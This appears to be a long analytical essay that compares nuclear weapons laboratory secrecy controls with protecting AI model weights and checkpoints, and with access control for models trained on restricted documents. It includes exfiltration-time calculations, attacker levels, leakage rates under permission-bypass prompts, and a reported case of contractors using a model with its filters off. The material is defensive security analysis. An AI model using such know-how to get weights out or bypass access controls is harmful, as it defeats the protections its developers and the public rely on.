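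The main objection to these controls is that an adversary can collect the pieces of information they leave unprotected. Livermore tested something close to this between 1964 and 1967, when it asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb using only public literature. Its specialists judged the design credible, and the laboratory then classified the work.

Supporters of high walls can also cite the same experiment. If capable newcomers could work out a basic design from a library, wider classification at Livermore would not have made the library's books unavailable. The disagreement is about whether keeping the material inside the wall secret is enough to stop someone who has everything outside it. The answer will differ between subjects and change as search tools improve.

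Baker and Hamilton accepted that Secret was probably the right level for the individual documents on the missing drives, but wanted the government to classify and encrypt large collections according to what their contents revealed together. This would put the strict controls on the collection and let researchers keep using single documents under ordinary rules. It helps only with collections the government makes, because the government can't control what an adversary compiles.

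### Waiting, duplicated work, errors and departures

Waiting is the cost of compartments and media controls on research with the most numbers, but those numbers come from a shutdown. A milestone missed in 2004 because access stopped for everyone is not evidence of how long an engineer normally waits for one report, or of whether she has other work to do in the meantime.

A laboratory could use its own records to measure routine waits for access. Suppose 1,000 researchers each wait five days a year and lose half that time. That is 2,500 lost days, or a year's work for about 11 full-time researchers at 230 working days each. These figures are invented, but real ones should be easy to collect because a computer can record when someone requests a file and when permission arrives.

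Nobody appears to have measured how much work compartments cause to be duplicated. Only someone with access to both groups' work can spot the duplication, and compartments keep the number of such people small. Some duplication is deliberate, since rival teams at Livermore and Los Alamos can check each other's designs, so counting all of it as waste would overstate the loss.

Undetected errors are even harder to measure, because people only hear about the ones somebody eventually caught. Feynman described one at Oak Ridge, where visiting Los Alamos physicists found workers storing enriched uranium in ways that risked an accidental chain reaction. The workers did not know of the danger because the Army had kept the purpose of their work and the relevant physics from them. Oppenheimer insisted that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there knew more,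 and they got the information.

The stand-down created another way for errors to occur, because several weapons programs met their deadlines by giving scientists less time to study test data. In 2005, managers reported that results so far had matched their models. That is reassuring, but they could have reported the same thing if a hurried analyst had missed a discrepancy.

The few figures on departures don't isolate security as the cause. One employee told Baker and Hamilton that the laboratory had lost half its computing-science staff in three years because of the emphasis on punishment. The Christian Science Monitor's *At labs, tighter security poses security threat* (2000) instead attributed an exodus from the main computer-science group to better offers from private companies, though it also reported that more people were refusing jobs at the laboratory. The dot-com boom was then at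 its height, and programmers were also leaving many employers that had no classified disks. A comparison with Los Alamos programmers who did only unclassified work might have separated the two explanations, since the same companies were presumably trying to hire them too.

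## Controlling access to model weights and checkpoints

An AI company can let a researcher use a model without giving her access to its weights. She sends a question, a server runs the model, and she gets an answer. A weapons laboratory cannot do the same with a report, because an engineer at Sandia has to read the report to use it and can remember part of it afterwards.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) treats this as a reason to concentrate on weights. Most people who work with weights do not need to read all of them freely, so a company can require them to work through an interface that resists copying. Many more people need to know a model's architecture (the structure its developers choose before training), and an engineer can memorize it.

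A thief also gains less from part of a model than from part of a weapons report, where ten pages could reveal the main secret. A tenth of a model's weights is close to useless because each answer depends on calculations that run through the whole model in sequence. The thief therefore needs nearly all of the file, which is enormous.

### How long a theft takes over a slow connection

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, or weights, and each takes up two bytes. The file is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. If the company limits all data leaving the computers that store the file to a total of 10 megabits per second, copying it out takes about 18.5 days, while copying out a 10-megabyte document takes 8 seconds.

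| Limit on outgoing data | 2 TB of weights | 10 MB document |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | Under 0.01 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 0.08 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 0.8 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 8 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 80 seconds |

The weights take 200,000 times as long to send as the document at any connection speed. To make the document take 18.5 days, the company would have to cut the connection to 50 bits per second, roughly the speed of a good typist. That is too slow for research, so limits on outgoing data protect weights well but do little to protect documents.

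A limit of 10 megabits per second would be enough for a company's own researchers, but not for a public chatbot with millions of users. Models produce text in tokens, which are short pieces of words that take up about four bytes each in English. The connection could therefore carry around 300,000 tokens a second, enough for 3,000 people or programs each receiving 100 tokens a second.

The 18.5-day estimate could be too low or too high. If security staff would notice anyone using more than a tenth of the connection, a thief would need 185 days to avoid detection, by which time the company might have a better model. But a thief may not need the full file, because engineers often round each weight to half a byte to save memory, and the model keeps most of its ability. That version is 0.5 TB and would take 4.6 days to copy at full speed, or 46 days at a tenth of it. A company should therefore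 base its limit on the smallest copy worth stealing.

Limiting a network does not stop a person from carrying model weights out on a drive. A pocket-sized drive can hold two terabytes, and OpenAI's weights reached Los Alamos in briefcases. An AI company that limits its network also needs the media controls that the weapons laboratories adopted after their losses, such as diskless workstations.

### RAND's five levels

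RAND defined its security levels by the attackers a company should be able to stop. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from leading AI companies but only two specialists in insider threats. They sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources. They acknowledged that these groups were points on a continuum and that some of the experts disagreed significantly.

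| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organized cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

Insiders become a main concern at SL3, the level at which RAND also recommended copy-resistant interfaces. More broadly, it advised keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, letting fewer people access them, and running a program to detect disloyal employees. At SL4 and SL5, the same measures have to work against an employee whom a foreign government has recruited or threatened, which is much harder than stopping someone who acts alone out of anger or greed.

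In 2024 RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, leading models that had leaked irreversibly. One was Meta's language model, whose weights appeared online in March 2023 while the company was sharing them with approved researchers. A limit on a company's own network can't protect the weights once the company has given someone else a full copy.

In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. She also said that some researchers still had weights on their laptops. Her estimate was informal and dates from May 2025, so it is a better guide to the companies' starting point than to their current security.

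### Weight enclaves

Lisa Thiergart, who gave that talk, helps lead the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose members include security staff from AI companies. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a first draft of the requirements. It concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips.

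The draft assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. No company can count on detecting every intruder that capable, so the draft relies partly on physical limits that should still hold after an intruder gets in undetected.

A company would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Within it, a few sealed areas called Weight Enclaves would hold the weights of models that need SL5 protection. Every program that accesses the weights directly would have to run inside an enclave, including programs that train the model, use it to answer questions, adjust it, or study its internal workings.

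Code can enter an enclave only after it has been tested and the company has signed it cryptographically, so the machines can reject any other code. The draft bans interactive coding there, so a researcher cannot type a line, look at the result and type another. The rules are looser elsewhere on the closed network, where people can try unreviewed code and AI models can run experiments they have written themselves, inside confined environments with few privileges.

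Hardware at the enclave's edge would limit how fast data could leave. The draft does not set a number, because the right limit depends on the model's size and on how slow a theft would have to be for the company to tolerate the risk. The draft also states that this approach assumes the model is much larger than the results people need to take out. A company with a small but dangerous model would need other controls.

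Companies can use less outgoing bandwidth by processing more data inside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or sending out totals instead of individual results. They also suggest having the strongest model plan an experiment and a weaker model outside the enclave carry it out. This last idea could save a lot of bandwidth, but a good research plan may be the kind of short, valuable document that a bandwidth limit does not protect.

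Each enclave must be in one building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Anything too large for the outgoing limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. These rules are a serious problem for companies that train one model across several sites, because in ordinary training the machines exchange updates every few seconds. For the trillion-parameter model, each full update could be as large as the model. The draft mentions carrying updates between sites once a day, but calls this speculative.

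The chips are not ready either. Under the draft, an AI chip must keep its memory closed to the computer it is plugged into, even if an attacker controls that computer. According to the draft, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for part of this protection, and commercial designs are generally not meant to resist physical attack. These designs also lack a defense against someone combining several permitted operations to get data out. Chip companies take years to add such features, so the task force wants AI companies to ask for them now.

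### Custodians and escorts

The task force sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, from those with ordinary corporate access at SenL-1 to custodians of the weights at SenL-5. All employees fill in a long disclosure form modeled on the one for government clearances. The company also interviews employees at the top two levels and their references. Employees at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts, those at SenL-4 must report travel, and custodians accept restrictions on what they do after leaving.

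The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. This is close to the yearly review in the Human Reliability Program (HRP), but the company has less information because it may use only lawful private sources. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the screening may not be enough against state intelligence services, and they list whether government help is needed as an open question.

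The draft requires two approvals for certain commands, a rule similar to requiring a second signature. Companies choose which commands it covers, with emphasis on those that involve protected models or their encryption keys, and at least one approver of any operation on the weights must be a custodian. The draft also requires two authorized people to be present at all times in the Red Zones, the hardened rooms that contain the closed network. This rule resembles the two-person concept at Pantex.

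The standard's stated aim is strong security that still lets people work effectively. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart argued that the extreme compartments typical of government programs would reduce productivity too much at AI companies. She also thought that engineers would refuse to move to desert sites near the data centers, and that companies could not replace the many foreign citizens on their staff. The draft addresses some of these concerns by allowing offices in cities such as San Francisco to join the closed network and permitting quick experiments outside the enclaves.

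The escort rule could undo much of that. Every place where people can reach the closed network, including the San Francisco office, must be a Red Zone, and only custodians may enter a Red Zone unescorted. Read literally, these rules mean that a SenL-4 researcher who never touches the weights would need a custodian with her all day while she tests code in the less restricted part of the network.

Suppose the office has 300 such researchers and one custodian can watch five of them. The company would need 60 custodians who did little but escort researchers. It could instead make all 300 researchers custodians, but then the most trusted group would include hundreds of people who do not need the weights. It would be better to require custodian status only in the rooms that contain the enclaves, and to let screened researchers work unescorted elsewhere on the closed network. The task force has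 not yet decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, so a later draft could make this distinction.

### What the companies say they do

The SL5 draft is a plan. Outsiders have to rely mostly on what the companies report about themselves to learn about current practice. Anthropic gave a fairly detailed account in its February 2026 risk report, which lists ten controls for the weights of its more capable models. Several of these controls have close counterparts at the weapons laboratories.

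| Anthropic's control, as the company describes it | Closest weapons-laboratory practice |
|---|---|
| A second employee approves requests for access to weights | Two-person rules |
| Staff with privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour | Authorizations that expire |
| Weights cannot go into storage outside the security perimeter | Controls on removable media |
| Only approved devices can log in to systems that hold weights | Approved classified networks |
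| The network limits the rate of outgoing data | None |

The other five are approved lists of software, physical security keys, separation between networks, central monitoring, and rejection of commands from unapproved locations. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the approval works. An employee who needs access logs in with a physical key and gives a justification, and a second person authorizes the request at that moment. The permission expires automatically. In one respect this is stricter than the published rules for weapons data, which do not require the holder of a Sigma 15 report to record the reason for sharing it.

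In 2025, Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data preliminary. It expected to tighten them until a thief could hardly remove the weights before someone noticed, and said it might eventually have to cut the weights off from outside networks. Setting the limits had already helped, because staff first had to find out what data was leaving and why. Anthropic also reported that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related jobs, and that it still had to reduce the number of exceptions to its controls.

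The February 2026 report excludes nation-states with advanced methods and "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that the company claims these controls stop. It defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. This definition does not depend on skill, so it includes an ordinary engineer who can request access.

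So the second approver makes it harder for someone with a stolen account to get in, but Anthropic does not claim that its controls as a whole would stop an engineer who is entitled to request access. At a weapons plant, the two-person concept is mainly meant to guard against an engineer with legitimate access.

OpenAI gave a similar but older account in June 2024, saying that access to stored research weights required approval from more than one person and that its research network could send data only to approved destinations. In the 2025 revision of its safety framework, Google DeepMind recommends security goals based on RAND's levels, from about SL2 for models that could seriously help with cyberattacks to about SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. A recommended level is weaker evidence of actual practice than a list of controls, and either company may have changed its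 practices since.

None of these accounts includes the number of people who can access the weights. That number would be one of the most useful figures to publish, because it would give attackers little help and readers could see whether it was rising or falling, as with the figures Los Alamos reported on unescorted access.

*Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the company's claim that it meets its own standard for protecting weights from corporate spies and ordinary employees. The dispute is hard to settle because Anthropic also serves its models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose staff have physical access to machines that Anthropic does not run.

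Anthropic also redacts parts of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly to avoid telling attackers about current protections, though all full-time employees can read the full version. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July provides for external review of the company's risk reports. A reviewer with access to the full text could check how many exceptions remain without publishing what they are.

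A company's own account of who can access its models can be incomplete, as an incident this year shows. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labeling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and used the models for purposes outside their work. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the usual filters that block biological information. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes.

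The key let the contractors send requests to the models but did not give them the weights. The company could cut off their access at once, whereas it could have done nothing about a stolen copy of the weights. But the contractors could still use a powerful model without its filters. Anthropic later said its February report had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk, and raised its February risk assessment from very low to low. An interface that resists copying of the weights still needs its own access list, because protecting the weights does not control who uses the model.

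### An inventory for checkpoints

A company that protects its final weights well can still lose the model through a forgotten checkpoint. Training software saves checkpoints automatically so that a crash does not waste weeks of work. Other teams copy them to test the model's progress, and backup systems copy them again.

Checkpoints that can restart training are larger than the weights alone because they include the optimizer state, the training software's record of how each weight has been changing. The software commonly stores each weight in four bytes, along with two running averages of four bytes each. A checkpoint for a trillion-parameter model is then 12 TB, which would take 111 days to copy out at 10 megabits per second. The extra size gives little protection, however, because someone who only wants to run the model can leave out the averages and round the weights, which reduces the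 copy to the usual 2 TB.

The number of copies is a bigger concern. A 90-day training run that saves a checkpoint every hour produces 2,160 checkpoints, which total about 26,000 TB. Companies delete most of these to save space, so they may not mind if a few hundred remain.

To protect model weights, RAND calls for a central inventory of production models (those in service), secure backups, checks that nobody has altered the files, and storage on servers instead of local devices. An inventory limited to production models would leave out nearly every checkpoint. Yet a checkpoint saved late in training may be almost as capable as the finished model and lack its safeguards.

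The Los Alamos inventory listed disks that didn't exist and omitted the USB drive. Developers should therefore create a record for a checkpoint only when the file exists, and storage systems should refuse any copy that has no record.

| Event | What the system records | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Training saves a checkpoint | Run, time, contents, location and deletion date | Nobody |
| A team wants a copy for testing | A new entry linked to the original; the copy omits the optimizer state | The person in charge of the run |
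| A backup system makes a copy | Location and who holds the encryption keys | One approval for the whole backup plan |
| Someone wants to keep a checkpoint longer | The reason and a new deletion date | The person in charge of the run |
| A checkpoint leaves the enclave on a drive | The drive, both carriers, the destination and a check on arrival | Two people, one of them a custodian |
| The deletion date arrives | Confirmation from every location, including backups | Nobody |

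Most of this takes no human time. The important default is that a checkpoint is deleted unless someone gives a reason to keep it. The weapons orders also require staff to destroy obsolete documents, but someone has to decide that each one is obsolete, and that decision is easy to put off.

The default should leave enough checkpoints for research. A company could keep every hourly checkpoint for two days, one a day for the next 12 days, and one a week after that. At the end of a 90-day run, it would have about 71 checkpoints instead of 2,160. An engineer who finds a fault within two days could go back to within an hour of it, while one who finds it a month later may have to restart from up to a week before it. Researchers who study how abilities develop during training would still have a weekly series.

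Each record should include a hash, a short code computed from the file, so that software can compare the inventory with the files in storage every night. Because a hash identifies only exact copies, programs that make rounded or adjusted versions of the model have to register those versions and protect them like the original.

If the nightly comparison finds a missing checkpoint, staff should first check whether the deletion program removed the file without updating the record. They should suspend copying from that storage area while they check, but other work can continue. Staff should respond faster to an unregistered file than to a missing one, because it may be a deliberate copy.

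### Four research tasks

How much an enclave slows research depends on whether someone needs raw access, meaning the ability to run any code on the weights and take the results out freely. Thiergart and colleagues put all four tasks below inside enclaves. The division of approvals is a proposal that follows from their rules.

| Task | What the researcher sends in | What comes out | Raw access | Where two people approve |
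|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (running the model) | Questions | Text | No | Changes to the software that serves the model |
| Fine-tuning (further training for a purpose) | Examples and settings | Test scores; the new model stays inside | No | New training code, and versions with weaker safeguards |
| Interpretability (studying how the model works inside) | Analysis code | Summaries and charts | Rarely | New code and unusually large results |
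| Debugging a failed training run | Diagnostic commands | Logs and measurements | Occasionally | Emergency sessions |

Inference is the workload best suited to an enclave because two people can approve the serving software once, and thousands of researchers can then send questions without anyone approving each one.

Fine-tuning is nearly as easy if researchers mostly change the examples and the settings. The approved program reads them, trains the model and reports how well the model performs. The company would still have to screen outside examples for material meant to corrupt the model, and the SL5 draft says that nobody can yet do this reliably against a skilled attacker.

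Some fine-tuned models deserve a second approval even when the code that makes them is old. Anthropic lists a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals, and a government version that refuses fewer national security requests. There are legitimate reasons to make such models, but a thief would probably prefer them to the ordinary model. The second person should therefore approve the model's purpose as well as the program that makes it.

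Interpretability research is harder to move into an enclave. Researchers try to work out what a model is computing by recording its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They often look at one result, change a few lines of code and try again, and the SL5 draft bans this interactive work.

The activations are also too large to take out. A model with 100 layers and 16,384 two-byte numbers at each layer would produce 3.3 megabytes for every token it reads. Sending the activations for a single 1,000-token page over a 10-megabit-per-second connection would take about 44 minutes, even with no other traffic. The analysis therefore has to happen inside, and only the findings can come out.

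A company can reduce the waiting in two ways. Researchers can write and test their code on a small, harmless model outside the enclave, then submit the finished version to it. Or the company can approve a set of common measurements in advance, such as the average activity of one layer on a given set of texts, and let researchers combine them without review. Neither fully replaces free exploration, because some behavior appears only in the largest models, and a researcher may not know which measurement she needs until she sees something odd.

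The approved measurements also need a limit on total output, because a patient insider could request many small results that together reveal a lot. A daily allowance for each researcher would be easier to enforce than a review of every request. If a project needed more, two people could approve a larger allowance.

If a training run on 20,000 chips stops, the company loses $40,000 an hour at an assumed $2 per chip per hour, so a three-hour wait for a second approver would cost $120,000. But engineers can usually start with logs of chip failures and training errors, and an approved program can restart the run from the last checkpoint, so nobody has to look at the weights for either step.

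Sometimes the logs are not enough to diagnose a fault. If certain numbers inside the model have grown out of control, for example, an engineer may need to search for them step by step. The company could write diagnostic programs in advance for the faults it expects. For other faults, it would probably need an emergency session, in which two engineers work together for a few hours at a terminal inside the enclave, with recording on and no way to copy files out. The SL5 draft's ban on interactive coding has no exception for such sessions.

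The second engineer has to understand the run well enough to question a strange command, so the company needs two qualified people on call at night instead of one. The company should also count its emergency sessions. One a year suggests the exception is working as intended, but one a week means the approved diagnostic programs are not good enough and engineers effectively have raw access.

Requiring a second person to approve every request would weaken the approvals that matter. If 200 researchers each made five requests a day and every review took five minutes, the company would need more than ten full-time reviewers, and they would soon be approving requests without reading them. If it required approval only for perhaps 40 changes and exports a day, two or three reviewers could spend half an hour on each.

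AI could do some of the reviewing. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. That seems reasonable for finding mistakes. But a copy of Claude should not count as the second approver for code that will run on Claude's own weights, because Claude is one of the things the enclave is supposed to contain.

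## Need-to-know for training data and for models trained on it

A person who is not allowed to read a report may still be able to learn some of its contents by questioning a model trained on it, without stealing the model's weights.

The rules for weapons data apply to documents, and each report has its own markings and permitted readers. Training uses every report to adjust the same weights, and afterwards nobody can identify which part of the weights came from a particular report. A laboratory could train a model on 10,000 reports with a dozen different groups of permitted readers and end up with one file and no obvious list of who may use it.

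Companies already have this problem. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, describes Bob, an employee who does not work in human resources. His company fine-tunes a model on internal documents that include its pay policies, then gives him access to the model. Bob could extract the policies on purpose or come across them by accident in ordinary use, such as drafting an email.

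### How much of the training data comes back out

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model repeats its training documents. They took 10,000 documents from a set of mathematical texts, gave the model the opening of each, and had it generate ten continuations. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation matched the original almost exactly.

| Model | Documents extracted |
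|---|---|
| Public model that had never seen the math documents | 0.1% |
| Model trained further on the math documents | 1.6% |
| FlexOlmo, which combines the math training with other parts | 0.7% |
| Model deliberately overtrained on a small dataset, to check the test | 60% |

The public model scored above zero because some texts are predictable from their first lines. Shi and colleagues consider 1.6 percent a small leak. They think it is probably an upper bound for their data, because the model was trained on the math documents three times and on most of the other sets once. Leaking weapons reports at the same rate, 160 out of 10,000, would be a serious incident.

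A model could also memorize more of a weapons archive than of the math texts. The overtrained model had gone through its data 100 times, and an archive contains drafts, revisions and copies that repeat the same passages. Removing duplicates before training helps, but Bhatt and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee against memorization, and that larger models tend to memorize more.

The test counts only text that is nearly word for word. A paraphrase would tell an engineer what a part is made of just as well as the original sentence. A model may also combine facts from several reports into an answer that none of them contains. This is the compilation problem again, but there is no binder that somebody could recognize and mark.

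Filtering the model's answers does not solve this, because a filter can match certain words or patterns but cannot detect whether an answer came from a document the user is not allowed to read.

Differential privacy is a more formal defense. The developer adds random noise during training so that no single document changes the model much. A number called ε sets the limit. Adding or removing one document can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 1.1 if ε is 0.1. But a compartment might hold 1,000 reports about one lock, and the factor for all of them together is e^100, which is too large to give any practical protection. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that adding enough noise to protect such large groups of documents would make the model perform too poorly to be useful.

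### Applying the weapons order to a trained model

The Department of Energy's 2026 order on weapon data does not mention AI models, so applying the order to them requires some inference. The department's classification guides may cover trained models, but many of those guides are classified.

The order's network rule requires a need to know "for the specific information being accessed". That phrase is clear for a paper report, but for a model it could mean either the answer on the screen or everything the model learned, because the weights that produce one answer hold traces of all the training documents.

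If the need-to-know rule applies to each answer, the laboratory has to know which documents shaped that answer, and nobody can reliably trace that inside a large model. If the rule applies to the whole model, every user must have a need to know for every document in the training set. The second reading is safer for a security officer to adopt, but it would leave most models with very few users.

It is also unclear whether weights count as a document. The department's definition includes "reproductions by any means or process (including electronic format)", which could cover a file that can reproduce parts of a report. There is a precedent for treating software as weapon data, since the abolished Sigma 18 category covered weapon design codes. A model trained to imitate the results of such a code would be much like the code itself.

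If the rule for documents with mixed contents also applies to weights, one Sigma 14 report among 10,000 in the training data would put the whole model in Sigma 14 and keep it off SIPRNet. A laboratory could argue that the report cannot be recovered from the weights, but it would have trouble proving this, because a failed extraction attempt shows only that one method did not work.

Old documents are a practical obstacle to training, because staff must check them for Sigma information before distributing them. Putting an old report into a training set looks a lot like distributing it if some of the model's users aren't allowed to read the original. A laboratory that wants to train on its archive may therefore have to review the archive first.

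Sites must also decide what to do with weapon data when the work that required it ends. They can shred a paper report, but to remove its contents from a model, they would have to retrain the model without the report or use "unlearning", which adjusts the weights to suppress certain material. Unlearning is unreliable because a little further training on a few examples can bring the material back.

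### Separate models for separate compartments

A laboratory could train a separate model for each compartment on only public text and that compartment's documents, and give each user only the models that match her authorizations. A model cannot reproduce a report that was never in its training data, so this prevents leaks between compartments through the weights.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call separate models the gold standard. They tested the idea by training small models on children's stories sorted into 48 topics, leaving certain topics out of each model's training data. They compared each model with an ordinary one trained on everything, using a measure called the compute ratio. A model trained without stories about deadlines had a ratio of 0.65 on those stories, meaning it predicted them as well as the ordinary model did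 65 percent of the way through its training. On a topic kept in the training data, the ratio was 0.99.

A score of 0.65 is fairly high for a topic the model never saw, presumably because children's stories have a lot in common. Topics in physics may also have a lot in common. Separate training stops a model from repeating another compartment's reports, but the model might still work out some of their contents from public science, as Livermore's inexperienced physicists did in the 1960s.

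Training on a narrow subject can also make a model worse at other subjects. When Shi and colleagues trained a general model further on computer code alone, its score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell from 57.0 to 30.0. Mixing general text into the further training should reduce the damage.

The main objection to separate models is cost, since five sets of permissions need five models. Starting from a shared public model makes this much cheaper. Shi and colleagues trained theirs on a trillion tokens of public text, then trained it further on 50 billion tokens for each specialized set, a twentieth as much. But the laboratory still has to run and update every model, including those that only a few people use.

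### A general model that looks documents up

Retrieval avoids training on restricted documents at all. The model learns only from public text, and the system finds relevant documents when somebody asks a question. For the engineer at Sandia, it would work like this:

1. The system checks who she is and which documents she may read.
2. It searches those documents and no others.
3. It puts the relevant passages into the model's prompt, along with her question.
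4. The model answers, and the system records which documents it used.

The access check has to happen before a report reaches the model, so that the answer can't contain anything from a report that fails the check. Some systems instead put restricted text into the prompt and rely on the model to withhold it.

*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models withhold text, using about 16,000 documents from a hospital setting, with four kinds of staff and four permission levels for each. The F1 score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and measures how accurately and completely the answers gave the information users were allowed to have.

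| Control | Leakage, Llama 3.1 8B | F1 | Leakage, Qwen2.5 7B | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 0.853 | 97.0% | 0.773 |
| Permission rules written in the prompt | 9.0% | 0.832 | 42.2% | 0.538 |
| PERMIT, the better of two versions | 0.0% | 0.828 | 2.5% | 0.804 |

PERMIT adjusts the numbers inside the model while the model writes, pushing them in a direction that matches the user's permission level. This adds almost no running time. When Sun and colleagues tried prompts designed to get around the permissions, Llama leaked restricted information in 1.0 percent of cases with PERMIT and in 14.0 percent with written rules.

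These were small models, and larger ones may follow written rules better. But with written rules, one model leaked more than four times as often as the other, so a laboratory would have to test every new model. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and recommend PERMIT as an addition to ordinary access control. That recommendation seems right for weapons data, because an engineer can ask 40 questions about restricted text in a morning, and a leak rate of 2.5 percent would mean one leak on average.

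Bhatt and colleagues want the system to check everyone who will see the result, not only the person asking. If the engineer asks for help replying to a physicist at Livermore, the system should use only documents that both may read. Otherwise the draft could include something he isn't allowed to see, and she could send it without noticing. If she reviews the draft, the system could ask for her explicit consent to include other material, but under the weapons rules her consent would not be enough.

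Retrieval needs no training on restricted data, but each question takes more computation because the model must also process the retrieved passages. Retrieval also works only if the search finds the right reports. Bhatt and colleagues think further training is a better way to give a model a specialist's knowledge, with retrieval as a supplement. A model that only looks things up may miss a pattern that runs through hundreds of test reports, because it reads a few passages at a time.

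Someone still has to decide which Sigma 15 reports the engineer's project needs, but retrieval lets the laboratory apply that decision to individual documents.

### Parts of a model that software can switch off

FlexOlmo is a compromise between training on restricted data and keeping it separate. The developers first train a public model. Each data owner takes a copy, freezes it, and trains a new block of weights, called an expert, beside the frozen public one. The owner hands over the expert but keeps the data. A small component called a router then selects which experts process each piece of text. The operator can exclude an owner's data by removing that owner's expert and its entry in the router.

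Shi and colleagues tested a version with three experts, for math, code and educational text, and compared it with a single model trained on all the data.

| Model | Average score on 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public model only | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo, without optional router training | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Single model on all the data, same training compute | 46.3 |
| Single model on all the data, twice the training compute | 51.5 |

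Keeping the data apart therefore lowered the score by 3.7 points compared with the best single model, but did not lower it compared with one trained on the same budget. The model also takes more computation to run. A later version with three active experts needed 2.5 times as much as an ordinary model of the original size.

The optional router training may be a weak point. It uses only public text, but the developers choose text that resembles each owner's private data, so the public part of the router could retain a faint trace of that data even after an expert is removed. A weapons laboratory could skip this training and lose about one point.

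Roland and colleagues built GRAM, an alternative to separate models that uses less computing power because it trains everything at once. Documents on a restricted subject mainly update a small module reserved for that subject, and switching off the module removes most of the model's ability in that subject. On the children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on the restricted topics it kept, against 0.96 for separate models, and needed one training run instead of five. A larger test covered virology, cybersecurity, a rare programming language and nuclear physics, with some of the physics papers taken from the Department of Energy's public research archive. GRAM matched separate models there too, and removed subjects better than they did when some of the training documents had no subject label, which would be useful for an old archive.

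But GRAM has a weakness that matters more for secrets than for general abilities. In the nuclear physics test, each batch of restricted documents also had a 50 percent chance of updating the shared weights, which are active for every user. Roland and colleagues showed that a limited amount of further training did not easily restore the removed abilities. They did not show that every fact from the restricted documents was gone, and a single fact can be Restricted Data (RD). FlexOlmo gives a stronger guarantee because it freezes the shared weights while each owner trains.

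Adapters are smaller than experts. An adapter is a compact set of extra weights that changes how a frozen model behaves. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, trained one for each security domain, meaning a set of records with the same access requirements. If a user had access to several domains, they tried three methods:

- Switching on all her adapters together and averaging their effects. Performance collapsed beyond two domains.
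- Merging her adapters into one in advance. This worked better, but got worse as the number of adapters grew.
- Training a new adapter for each combination of domains. This performed best and took the most computation, because the same documents go into several adapters.

They also proposed a way to audit such a system. The auditor asks the same questions with and without permission for the relevant domain. If the answers are about as good both times, the system isn't separating the domains. A laboratory could use this test on any of the designs here.

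*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) proposes using a secret key to choose one adapter for each request, which makes access easier to log. *SecureLLM* (2024) combines separately tuned parts to match a user's permissions, but tests this only on turning questions into database queries. *DOMBA* (2024) trains two models on documents with different access levels and averages their predictions in a way that favors the lower probability. If only one model has seen a secret, the other will usually give it a low probability, so the combined model is unlikely to reveal it. DOMBA therefore suits a shared writing assistant better than a tool for weapons designers, who need the facts it holds back.

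Researchers disagree about whether such separation can work. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that it is nearly impossible to separate restricted knowledge cleanly from general ability without making the model worse. The results for FlexOlmo and GRAM suggest that the loss in performance can be small, though GRAM was tested only on models of up to 5 billion parameters, far smaller than leading models.

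### One model for people with access to everything

The last design trains a single model on all the documents and gives access only to people who may read all of them. Bhatt and colleagues derive it from the strict principle that a user may have a tuned model only if she is authorized for every document used to tune it. This design is the simplest to justify under the weapons order, and it avoids the accuracy loss from dividing the data.

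Each document added to the training data can reduce the number of users allowed to use the model. Bhatt and colleagues draw a line between each user and each document she may read, then look for a group of users and a group of documents in which every user has a line to every document. Those users can safely use a model trained on those documents.

Finding the group with the most lines is computationally very hard in general. Microsoft's shortcut starts from existing access lists. For each list, the software finds all the documents that everyone on it may read, then adds any other users who can read the same documents. Microsoft uses a version of this method in Copilot Tuning, a product that tunes models on a company's own data.

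Access lists change after training. If an employee loses access to a document the model was trained on, she must also lose access to the model, or the company must retrain it without that document.

### Three compartments and 100 users

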